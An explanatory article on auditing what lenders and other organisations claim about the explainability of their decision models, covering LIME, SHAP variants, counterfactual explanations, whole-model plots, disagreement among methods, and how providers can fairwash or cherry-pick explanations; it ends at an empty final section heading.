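# Explainability auditing platforms and what they can verify about AI transparency claims

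## What an explainability audit examines

An explainability audit checks what an organisation says about how its software reaches decisions about people. Banks, employers, universities and welfare agencies use such software to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place or a payment, and they often describe it as transparent or explainable. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general standard on auditing from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as an independent, documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. Criteria for explanations are much less settled than criteria for company accounts, so a good part of the auditor's work is finding out exactly what the organisation has claimed.

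### A refused loan

Suppose a consumer lender receives an application for a €10,000 loan. The lender has a model, meaning a mathematical function fitted to the records of past borrowers, that estimates the chance that an applicant will default. It uses about forty facts about the applicant, including income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 10 percent. This applicant earns €28,000 and her estimate is 14 percent, so the lender refuses her and tells her by letter that the reason is her low income.

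How the lender arrived at that sentence depends on the model. If it is a short scorecard with fixed points for each answer, anyone can add up the points and see where the applicant lost them. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable because its builders kept it simple enough for people to follow the calculation itself. People cannot do this with a model that combines several hundred decision trees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a bank with such a model could put in the letter: the input that mattered most according to a local approximation, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer makes up afterwards.

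A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision produced by a separate method after the model is built, without simplifying the model itself. Some methods, the best known being SHAP and LIME, produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the decision. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome ("with €6,000 more income you would have got the loan"). Both are usually local explanations, meaning that they describe a single decision, such as one loan refusal, and the lender may treat other applicants quite differently.

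Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that where the stakes are high, organisations should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A lender that took this advice would make its auditor's job much easier, since the model would be its own explanation. However, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that lending has expanded from scorecards to more complex models.

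The explanation provider runs the model and issues the explanations. In the example, the provider is the lender, and the recipient is the applicant or someone who asks on her behalf. The auditor examines the model, the explanations or both.

### Two activities that share a name

The literature does not always distinguish auditing explanations from auditing with explanations, which means using them to learn about the model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations help with the second task. Their auditor submits an application, receives a decision with an explanation, and wants to know whether the model responds to one particular input, such as a home postcode that may stand in for race. The simplest case is a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a cut-off. If the explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the nearest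 application that would get the opposite decision, the auditor needs only one query. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the counterfactual changes every input to which the model gives weight and no others. The auditor only has to check whether the postcode changed.

That result depends on the provider answering truthfully, which Yadav and colleagues assume for their main results. Without that assumption, the explanations themselves need auditing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this case in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, and observe that earlier work on audits had mostly used explanations to examine models. Their auditor pools decisions and explanations from many people and looks for contradictions. For example, the lender's explanation might amount to a rule that it refuses applicants with a file like this one and an income under €30,000.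 If the pool contains several such people whom the lender accepted, the explanation is wrong about them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat passing this check as necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can fit the nearby decisions and still mislead in some other way.

An auditor needs some reason to believe the lender's explanations before citing them as evidence about the model. Otherwise, an explanation the lender offers to show its fairness is, in the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

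### Four kinds of transparency claim

A transparency claim is a statement by a provider about what its system does, what drives its decisions, or how well people can understand them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates transparency (information about the system is available), explainability (people can make sense of its workings) and auditability (outsiders can assess it against a standard). Explainability and auditability can each exist without the other. For example, a lender that opened its model and logs to an auditor but told applicants nothing would be auditable but not explainable. It helps to sort transparency claims by what would show them to be false.

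A lender's **disclosure claim**, "we tell people that AI is used," is false if the lender ran some applications through the model without telling those applicants. An auditor can check this by comparing decision logs with letters and application forms, without running the model. Even if the claim is true, an applicant may have no idea why the lender refused her. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes disclosing that AI is used from disclosing how it is used.

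An auditor can disprove a claim about mechanism, such as "postcode plays no part," by finding one pair of applications that differ only in postcode but get different decisions. Yadav and colleagues call an input sensitive if such a pair exists for it. Failing to find a pair in a thousand attempts is weaker evidence, because postcode might matter only for applicants with an unusual combination of debts and employment.

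Mechanism claims also need careful wording. "Postcode played no part in your refusal" concerns one decision, and a local explanation that leaves postcode out supports at most that claim. The same model may change the outcome for other applicants because of where they live. A lender could also remove postcode but keep a substitute, such as distance to the nearest branch. Test pairs that differ only in postcode would then get identical results, even though location was still driving refusals. "Race plays no part" can mislead in the same way when race was never an input but postcode carries much of the same information. Before testing, the auditor has to settle with the lender whether the claim covers one decision or all of them, and whether it covers only the named input or its substitutes too.

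**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The claim an audit examines is "our reasons are the model's reasons." The clearest failure would be a refusal letter that cites income when the model ignores it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because an explanation has to be accurate about the model but often leaves unclear what it asserts. "Your income is too low" might mean that the refusal depended on income, that income was enough to produce it, or that income contributed the largest share.

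They give an example in which these readings give different answers. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 (in log-odds, a rescaled probability), but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method they examine, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, divides the joint effect evenly, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A letter that gives two reasons therefore names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons listed. If that figure was a clerical error, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it. The letter reports shares of the score accurately but is a poor guide to what would have helped, so an auditor who certifies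 it as faithful should say in which sense.

Only evidence from people can test the claim that applicants understand the explanations. The claim is false if applicants who have read the letter cannot say what it told them, or if they come away with a false belief, for instance that a raise of €6,000 guarantees a loan next year. Comprehension is independent of faithfulness to the model: a table of forty contributions to three decimal places may match the model exactly but be useless to a borrower, and a reason everybody understands, such as "your income is too low", may be untrue. US notices of credit refusal have to be both accurate and understandable. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official reading of the rules, under which reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and also describe the aim that applicants should see where they fell short and be able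 to correct errors. Software that queries the model can help check accuracy, but it cannot test whether applicants understand the explanation.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

How hard an auditor should question an explanation depends a good deal on what the provider stands to gain. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing from an explanation. Debugging is the standard case. If the lender's engineers ask why the model rates a group of safe borrowers as risky, they all benefit from an accurate explanation that leads them to a miscoded data field. A company that builds a skin cancer detection tool and works closely with the doctors who use it is in a similar position.

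In the case of the refused loan, by contrast, the applicant may want to argue that the decision was discriminatory. The lender knows this when it writes to her, and it gains from an explanation she cannot contest. Bordt and colleagues call such settings adversarial. They point out that many technical papers on explanation methods implicitly assume cooperation, while legal discussion of explanations is mostly about people in the applicant's position. "Adversarial" refers to incentives, so the term applies even if the lender is honest, which the applicant has no way of telling.

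A provider can also mislead people with true explanations. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a rejected applicant, truthfully, that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have succeeded had she been a man. The lender had said that he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, which would have selected the one about gender, but he sent her the other. A test of whether the explanation correctly describes the model would miss this, because the fault is in how he chose between true explanations. Hinns and colleagues find that an auditor may fail to detect such a choice even with full access to the procedure that generated the explanations.

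Explanations from human experts often work better than this because people can consult the same expert repeatedly. We come to trust a doctor or a mechanic whose explanations keep holding up, and Bordt and colleagues argue that an expert who expects to be asked again has a motive to be correct. The applicant gets one letter and may never deal with the lender again. An auditor who collects letters from many applicants restores some of that repetition, because a false reason in one letter can contradict the others. Bordt and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims in adversarial settings, and that an authority unwilling to leave the provider any discretion would have to require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

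### First, second and third parties

The auditor's incentives also matter, and the standard labels for audits cause confusion. Under the ISO definitions, an organisation carries out a first-party audit on itself or has someone do so on its behalf. A second-party audit is carried out by a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation, or by someone acting for that party. Independent bodies, such as certification firms and government regulators, carry out third-party audits.

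Writers on AI often classify auditors by whether the audited organisation has hired them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a second-party auditor as a contractor of the developer, such as a consulting firm, and a third-party auditor as one with no contractual relationship with the developer. A certification firm that the lender pays is therefore a third party under ISO's definition but a second party under this one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also uses "third-party" only for auditors whom the organisation has not hired, and includes journalists and non-profits. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) say that the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. They cite the 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged a non-profit, as an example of a third-party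 audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example of a firm auditing itself that appears to be the same assessment.

The contractual sense is more useful for judging explanations because the label then shows who pays the auditor. It also shows a trade-off between access and freedom to publish. The lender's own audit team can see everything, but Verma and colleagues report that internal findings rarely reach outsiders. A hired firm sees what its contract allows and may be unable to publish. A consumer group with no contract can publish what it likes but may have only the letters that applicants have passed on.

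### Accountability

Organisations commission audits, and legislators demand them, largely in the name of accountability. Most of this literature uses the definition Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, illustrates this with the Magna Carta of 1215, which provided for twenty-five barons, any four of whom could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress. If he gave none, the barons could use force. Kun argues that there is no accountability without sanction. For the lender, the forum might be a regulator, a court or its own board.

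In an explanation, the lender answers for its own conduct, and the audit tests whether that answer is true. This is useful because a forum that judges the lender on false information will judge badly. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audit results as information that a forum still has to understand and apply.

Facebook's civil rights auditors showed their independence, but it made little difference because nobody could force the company to adopt all their proposals. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors' scathing 89-page report of July 2020 described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook replied that it would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and the German Marshall Fund notes that no mechanism existed to make it do more.

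A weak audit can be worse than no audit, because a regulator who believes that someone has already checked the lender's letters has less reason to ask for the model. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the result. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) points out that audits of hiring tools in New York City can satisfy the city's law without fully assessing bias, and warns that inadequate audits lend credibility to inadequate systems.

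Raji and colleagues credit other external investigations of algorithms with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of deployed systems. The investigators could not order any of this themselves, but courts, legislators and companies under public pressure acted on their findings.

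## How explanations are computed, and why one decision has several

The lender in the earlier example told the applicant that her income was too low. A post hoc method could have produced that reason by fitting a simple model to the lender's model near her application, by dividing the model's estimate for her among its forty inputs, or by searching for a change to her application that would have got her the loan. Each approach needs little more than the ability to run the lender's model on made-up applications. The approaches can give different reasons for the same refusal, and much of the difference comes from settings that the applicant never sees.

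### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It relies on the fact that a function that is complicated overall may be close to a straight line near one applicant.

The software first makes several thousand altered copies of the application, each of which keeps some of the applicant's values and replaces the rest. It runs the lender's model on every copy and records the estimates. It then gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, so that a copy with two changes counts for more than a copy with thirty. Finally, it fits a linear model with only a few inputs to these results. The coefficients of that small model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

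$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the lender's model, *g* is a candidate from the family *G* of linear models, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a string of ones and zeros recording which values the copy kept. *D* measures distance from the original application *x*, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω is infinite for any *g* with more than *K* inputs, which keeps the explanation short. Trying every set of *K* inputs would take too long, so the software picks *K* inputs with the lasso (a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero) and then refits their coefficients by least squares. This took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies and a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

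Someone has to choose σ, and no value is obviously right. Suppose the lender's model has a sudden jump in risk when income falls below €30,000 and a gentle slope everywhere else. With a small σ, an applicant on €28,000 may get an explanation dominated by the jump, while a large σ blends the jump into the slope and makes income look less important. The copies are also random, so two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model bends sharply even close to the applicant, no linear explanation may fit it, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

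LIME can also help people find faults in a model. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right about 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure didn't show. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

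### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When the method is applied to a model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives the example of a credit-default model whose output was 1.00 for one borrower and 0.53 on average. The method divided the 0.47 difference among the inputs, assigning 0.36 to the borrower's unpaid balance.

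To find an input's share, imagine revealing the applicant's details to the model one at a time in random order. Each detail shifts the expected prediction, and the input takes credit for the shift that occurs when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is the average of those shifts over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

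*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are available. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before input *i*. Forty inputs have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so the software usually works from a sample or uses known structure in the model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea and several existing methods together under the name SHAP. They proved that among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They also showed that LIME's regression yields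 Shapley values if a specific set of weights replaces its distance weights, so some of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP comes from how each weights the altered copies.

This uniqueness theorem takes *v* as given. A model built for forty inputs usually will not run on twelve, so the software has to fill in the other twenty-eight, which it can do in several reasonable ways. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that many different Shapley values are therefore in use despite the theorem.

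### Two correct SHAP reports on one refusal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. In a lending version of it, the model has two inputs: x1 is 1 if the applicant lives in a flagged postcode, and x2 is 1 if her income is low. The model outputs x1, where 1 means refusal, and ignores x2. In the lender's data the two flags always agree, and each is 1 for half of the applicants. For an applicant with both flags, the model outputs 1. The average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between postcode and income is 0.5.

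Suppose the software has only her income flag and must fill in her postcode. It can draw a postcode from all applicants, regardless of income, which gives an expected output of 0.5. Or it can use the correlation between income and postcode. Everyone in the data with a low income lives in a flagged postcode, so the expected output is then 1.

| | Fill in independently | Fill in from the correlated data |
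|---|---|---|
| Expected output with neither flag | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With the postcode flag only | 1 | 1 |
| With the income flag only | 0.5 | 1 |
| With both flags | 1 | 1 |
| **Postcode's share** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Income's share** | **0** | **0.25** |

In the left-hand column, revealing income never changes the output, so postcode gets the full 0.5. In the right-hand column, whichever flag is revealed first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each flag is revealed first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25.

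Both reports apply the formula correctly, and both are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values the second way, using conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the inputs are independent, which produces the first report. The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and income and postcode rarely are.

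A lender with the second report could tell this applicant that low income was one of the two largest factors in her refusal, although income is not an input to the model. The figure of 0.25 is calculated correctly, but a letter giving low income as a reason would be false on any ordinary reading. It would also be hard to reconcile with the US rule that a notice should describe the factors the lender actually considered.

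Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is right for this kind of question. They treat the inputs as causes of the model's output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. If someone changes one input by hand, the others stay as they were, and the calculation should reflect that. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than their definition, and attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the correlations more precisely make it worse.

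*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious drawbacks to both methods. Independent filling makes the software run the model on combinations that nobody in the data has, such as a flagged postcode with a high income, and the model's output for these may be little better than a guess. Conditional filling, which uses correlations in the data, avoids this but requires a second model of how all the inputs are related. Conditional filling is useful in audits, however. If an auditor adds race to the inputs of a model that relies on postcode, conditional filling will give race a share wherever the two are related, whereas independent filling will give it zero.

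A third version adds assumptions about cause and effect in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) counts the total effect of an input, including its effects through other inputs. Suppose that low incomes push people into flagged postcodes. Changing income would then change the postcode and so the decision, and income and postcode again get 0.25 each. If instead living in the postcode lowers people's incomes, income gets nothing. The data look the same in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from the lender's records which is true.

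For a dispute about what the model used, independent filling seems to me the better method, because it matches what happens when someone changes an input and reruns the model. In any case, an auditor who receives a SHAP report should find out which version of SHAP it uses before interpreting the numbers.

### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the application *x′* closest to the real one, *x*, that would receive a different decision. It minimises the distance *d(x, x′)* subject to *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*, where *f* is the model that makes the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed this approach for automated decisions, describes the result as the "closest possible world" in which the applicant succeeds.

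Whoever sets up the search decides what counts as close. Hinns and colleagues give the example of an applicant aged 25 who earns €25,000. The model would accept the same person at 35 with an income of €65,000, or at 70 with the same income, though either counterfactual is of little use as advice to a 25-year-old. The second is closer if the rule is to change as few inputs as possible, but the first is closer by ordinary distance, with age and income on comparable scales.

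The search adds more variation. DiCE, a program for generating varied counterfactuals, has a random mode that replaces one of the applicant's values with a value from somebody else's record, then tries two at a time, and so on. It stops as soon as the decision flips, so a different random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) can produce a different explanation.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines counterfactuals and the short lists of main reasons that US lenders have long given for refusals. Both pick out a few inputs from many, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this selection gives decision makers unchecked power. They also warn that a model's inputs do not correspond neatly to things people can do. For example, our applicant could raise her income by changing employer,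 but that would reset her years in the current job, and the model might refuse her again.

### Curves for the whole model

A regulator may care less about one refusal than about how the model treats income in general. The usual tool is a partial dependence plot. To find its height at €28,000, the software sets everyone's income to €28,000, leaves their other details alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the results:

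$$\mathrm{PD}(x_1)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_1,\,x_{i,2})$$

where *x*<sub>i,2</sub> stands for the other details of person *i*. Repeating this for many incomes gives a curve.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) explains what goes wrong when inputs are correlated. If high earners apply for large loans, the average at €28,000 includes imaginary people who earn that much and want to borrow ten times their salary. The training data contains nobody like them, and a flexible model such as a set of decision trees cannot extrapolate reliably. Averaging only over people who really earn about €28,000 gives what Apley calls a marginal plot, but that curve mixes the effect of income with the effect of everything that goes along with it. The two SHAP reports came from filling in missing inputs in these same two ways. In the two-flag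 model, which ignores income, the partial dependence curve for income is flat at 0.5, while the marginal plot climbs from 0 to 1.

Apley's solution is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. The software cuts the income range into narrow bands. For people who really earn between €27,000 and €29,000, it computes the model's estimate with their income at the bottom of the band and again at the top, and averages the difference. Adding up these differences band by band gives the curve. In the limit of very narrow bands, this is

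$$\mathrm{ALE}(x_1)=\int_{z_0}^{x_1} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X_1,X_2)}{\partial x_1}\,\middle|\,X_1=z\right]dz-\text{constant}$$

The people in each band are real apart from a small change in income, so there is little extrapolation. Taking differences within the same person also removes the influence of the other inputs. But ALE can't separate two inputs that always move together, as the flags do, because no nearby data shows one changing without the other. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds importance scores on the same principle. These scores resembled Shapley-based ones and took much less computation when the model could extrapolate reliably, and they were more consistent across repetitions when it could not.

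Curves like these can support or undermine a claim about the model as a whole, but they cannot explain an individual refusal. If a postcode raised the estimated risk for tenants and lowered it by the same amount for homeowners, its average effect could be zero. Apley therefore also defines plots for pairs of inputs, which would reveal that pattern.

### The argument that no true explanation exists

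Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor has nothing to compare such reports against. People want explanations so that they can contest a decision or do better next time, and only a true explanation helps with either. But an explanation method can only use what is in the data. If smoking caused a patient's illness and the records contain only age and blood pressure, the method may well give age as the explanation.

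Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated function, there is no mathematically unique way to determine how much each input contributed to an output. LIME examines how the function behaves close to an applicant's inputs, and SHAP compares her with a reference population. Other methods retrain the model without certain inputs or measure how much her inputs would have to change to produce a different decision. These methods are all plausible, but they give different results. Researchers can reject a method whose output does not depend on the model, but they have no general way to decide which of two explanations from the remaining methods is more correct. Bordt and colleagues compare this to clustering, where several groupings of the same data may be equally defensible.

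A provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's can therefore pick the explanation that suits it. It chooses the method, the settings and the reference data. It also chooses the model, usually from several that predict about equally well.

The two-flag model refuses because of the postcode, and anyone who can run it can find that out, so the strongest form of the claim that no true reason exists goes too far. Bordt and colleagues have more complicated functions in mind, but even with those, much of the ambiguity comes from asking a vague question. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. The answer follows once the method, the way of filling in inputs and the reference data are fixed. At present the provider usually makes those choices, so the practical part of the argument still holds.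 Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, which would let an auditor redo the calculation but not find out whether the provider had tried other assumptions first.

### What Bordt and colleagues found in experiments

Bordt and colleagues varied these choices on small public datasets to show how much freedom a provider has. They first trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 from twelve inputs. The model combined many small decision trees and was right 87 percent of the time. They then explained its prediction for one person with four methods: the standard SHAP calculation for trees, LIME, a score based on DiCE's counterfactuals, and SHAP with Janzing and colleagues' independent filling. The results differed markedly; for instance, standard SHAP gave age a large share, while the DiCE-based score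 ranked capital gains first.

The second dataset, German Credit, describes loan applicants by twenty inputs. With a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. They also trained two models of similar accuracy, 76 and 74 percent, and chose a typical applicant for whom both gave the same decision. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. A lender that replaces its model with a similarly accurate one could make much of its earlier advice to an applicant wrong without changing its decision.

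Attributions also depended on the model. On a set of diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. The explanations can differ because the two models are different functions, not because SHAP is at fault. The difference matters because the provider can rarely give a compelling reason for choosing one model over the other.

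A sensible-looking explanation may be weak evidence that a model is accurate. Bordt and colleagues used breast cancer data to train one classifier on the real diagnoses and another of the same type on random labels. The first was 96 percent accurate and the second 36 percent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Finally, they constructed a toy dataset with two population groups and used SHAP to explain one person's result twice, first with everybody as the reference population and then with only that person's group. The change moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. The two flags show why. If the lender compares our applicant only with others from flagged postcodes, all of them were refused too, so there is no difference to explain and postcode gets zero.

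Most of these are individual cases that the reader compares by eye, although the appendix gives the first six people in the test data rather than hand-picked ones. The cases show that a provider has these options, but not how often methods disagree, which other researchers have measured.

### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared. They were bothered when methods listed different top inputs, ranked them differently, or gave the same input different signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against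 it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of inputs that appear in both methods' top-*k* lists. Suppose one method lists income, debts and postcode, in that order, and another lists income, postcode and years in the job. Income and postcode appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only inputs that also hold the same position in both lists. Only income does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Other measures check whether the signs match or compare the order of inputs that the user cares about.

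The researchers applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top inputs that two methods have in common, looked better. But the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs, so any two lists must share at least three, and the score cannot fall below 0.6. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is an input. For the news articles, rank agreement over the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

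On images, by contrast, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches of each picture, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Methods that scored single pixels disagreed almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.001 for one pair. The amount of disagreement may therefore depend heavily on how finely the methods divide the input. A lender that groups forty inputs under six headings might get more consistent but vaguer explanations.

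In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendant model and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants picked SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements in which it appeared and one of the gradient-based methods in 7 percent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky in an audit, since a biased model may rely on factors that nobody expects.

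The study's best-known figure is that 86 percent of practitioners resolve disagreements between explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb or do not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no answer, and two used a measure of faithfulness, though such measures have problems too.

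One response is to build models on which the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the methods disagree. This would spare a lender contradictory reports. But agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right, particularly if developers trained the model to produce it.

Counterfactual methods vary just as much. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compared ten algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the applicant's bank account status, and another changed only the figure for other investments. A third changed all fourteen inputs, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. A provider could have included any of the inputs in the explanation by switching algorithms.

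### Where several explanations are useful

Goethals and colleagues do not think this variety is necessarily bad, and Bordt and colleagues agree when everyone involved wants the same thing. Both SHAP reports on the two-flag model are true, and engineers checking the model would learn more from the two together than from either alone. The report with 0.5 and 0 shows that the model reads only the postcode. The report with 0.25 and 0.25 shows that income carries the same information in their data, so they could replace the postcode with income without changing any decision on those records.

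Applicants can also benefit from having several explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests that several diverse counterfactuals may help more than the closest one. Someone who cannot earn more may be able to pay off a credit card or ask for a smaller loan. A lender that sent all three options would also have less room to hide an awkward one, though it would still decide which three to send. The objection from Bordt and colleagues therefore applies mainly to letting an interested party choose among explanations in private, and less to having many of them.

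### Fairwashing and cherry-picking

Fairwashing means presenting explanations that make a model look fairer than it is, which deprives people of grounds to contest its decisions. Goethals and colleagues describe it as the most studied motive for misusing explanations, alongside profit and promoting the provider's own beliefs. Several research groups have shown that a determined provider can manipulate post hoc explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, regard fairwashing as a risk built into all post hoc explanation. The examples above give some support to that view, since a provider may only need to choose which explanation to present.

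Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking of explanations and examine whether an auditor could detect it. Their definition assumes a procedure that specifies which models and search methods may produce counterfactuals and how to rank the results. A provider cherry-picks if it reports any explanation other than the top-ranked one. An auditor can therefore prove cherry-picking by finding one higher-ranked explanation, but to clear the provider, the auditor must rule out every alternative, including those the provider never disclosed.

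In one experiment with the census income data, the provider secretly avoids counterfactuals that change sex, relationship or marital status. He discloses his model, his code and ten random seeds for DiCE, so the auditor can regenerate ten candidates per person. If he says he picks the candidate at the smallest distance, the auditor finds mismatches among the first ten people. If he says he picks the one with the fewest changes, many candidates tie, and the auditor finds no mismatches among the first ten people but eight among the first 100.

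Without the random seeds, an auditor is less able to tell whether sensitive inputs were excluded from the search for an explanation. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, once with all inputs open to change and once with the sensitive ones excluded, and averaged the results over 500 people each time. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search needed fewer changes per person, although a restriction would be expected to increase the number. This happened because DiCE stops at the first success, and the restriction sometimes steered it away from pointless edits. In the other 75 pairs the restricted search needed at least as many changes, so the exclusion may leave some statistical trace over many runs, but an auditor who sees only one run would probably not recognise it.

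Claims about simple models are easier to check. If a lender says it uses a linear scorecard, its explanations must be consistent with one. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts people of one gender only above €50,000 and people of the other only below it. No linear model can follow this rule, so a set of explanations that showed it would prove that the lender had misdescribed its system.

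For other models, they recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance. Providers should disclose all settings, seeds and how much computing they used, and where randomness is unavoidable, a policy should fix the seeds before anyone sees the results. Even then, an auditor who reruns the procedure and gets the same explanation has confirmed only that the stated procedure can produce it, and the provider may have tried many other procedures before choosing that one. Hinns and colleagues therefore want high-stakes sectors such as banking to agree on common methods and ranking rules, which would take most of these decisions away from individual lenders.

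## What audit platforms take in, test and report

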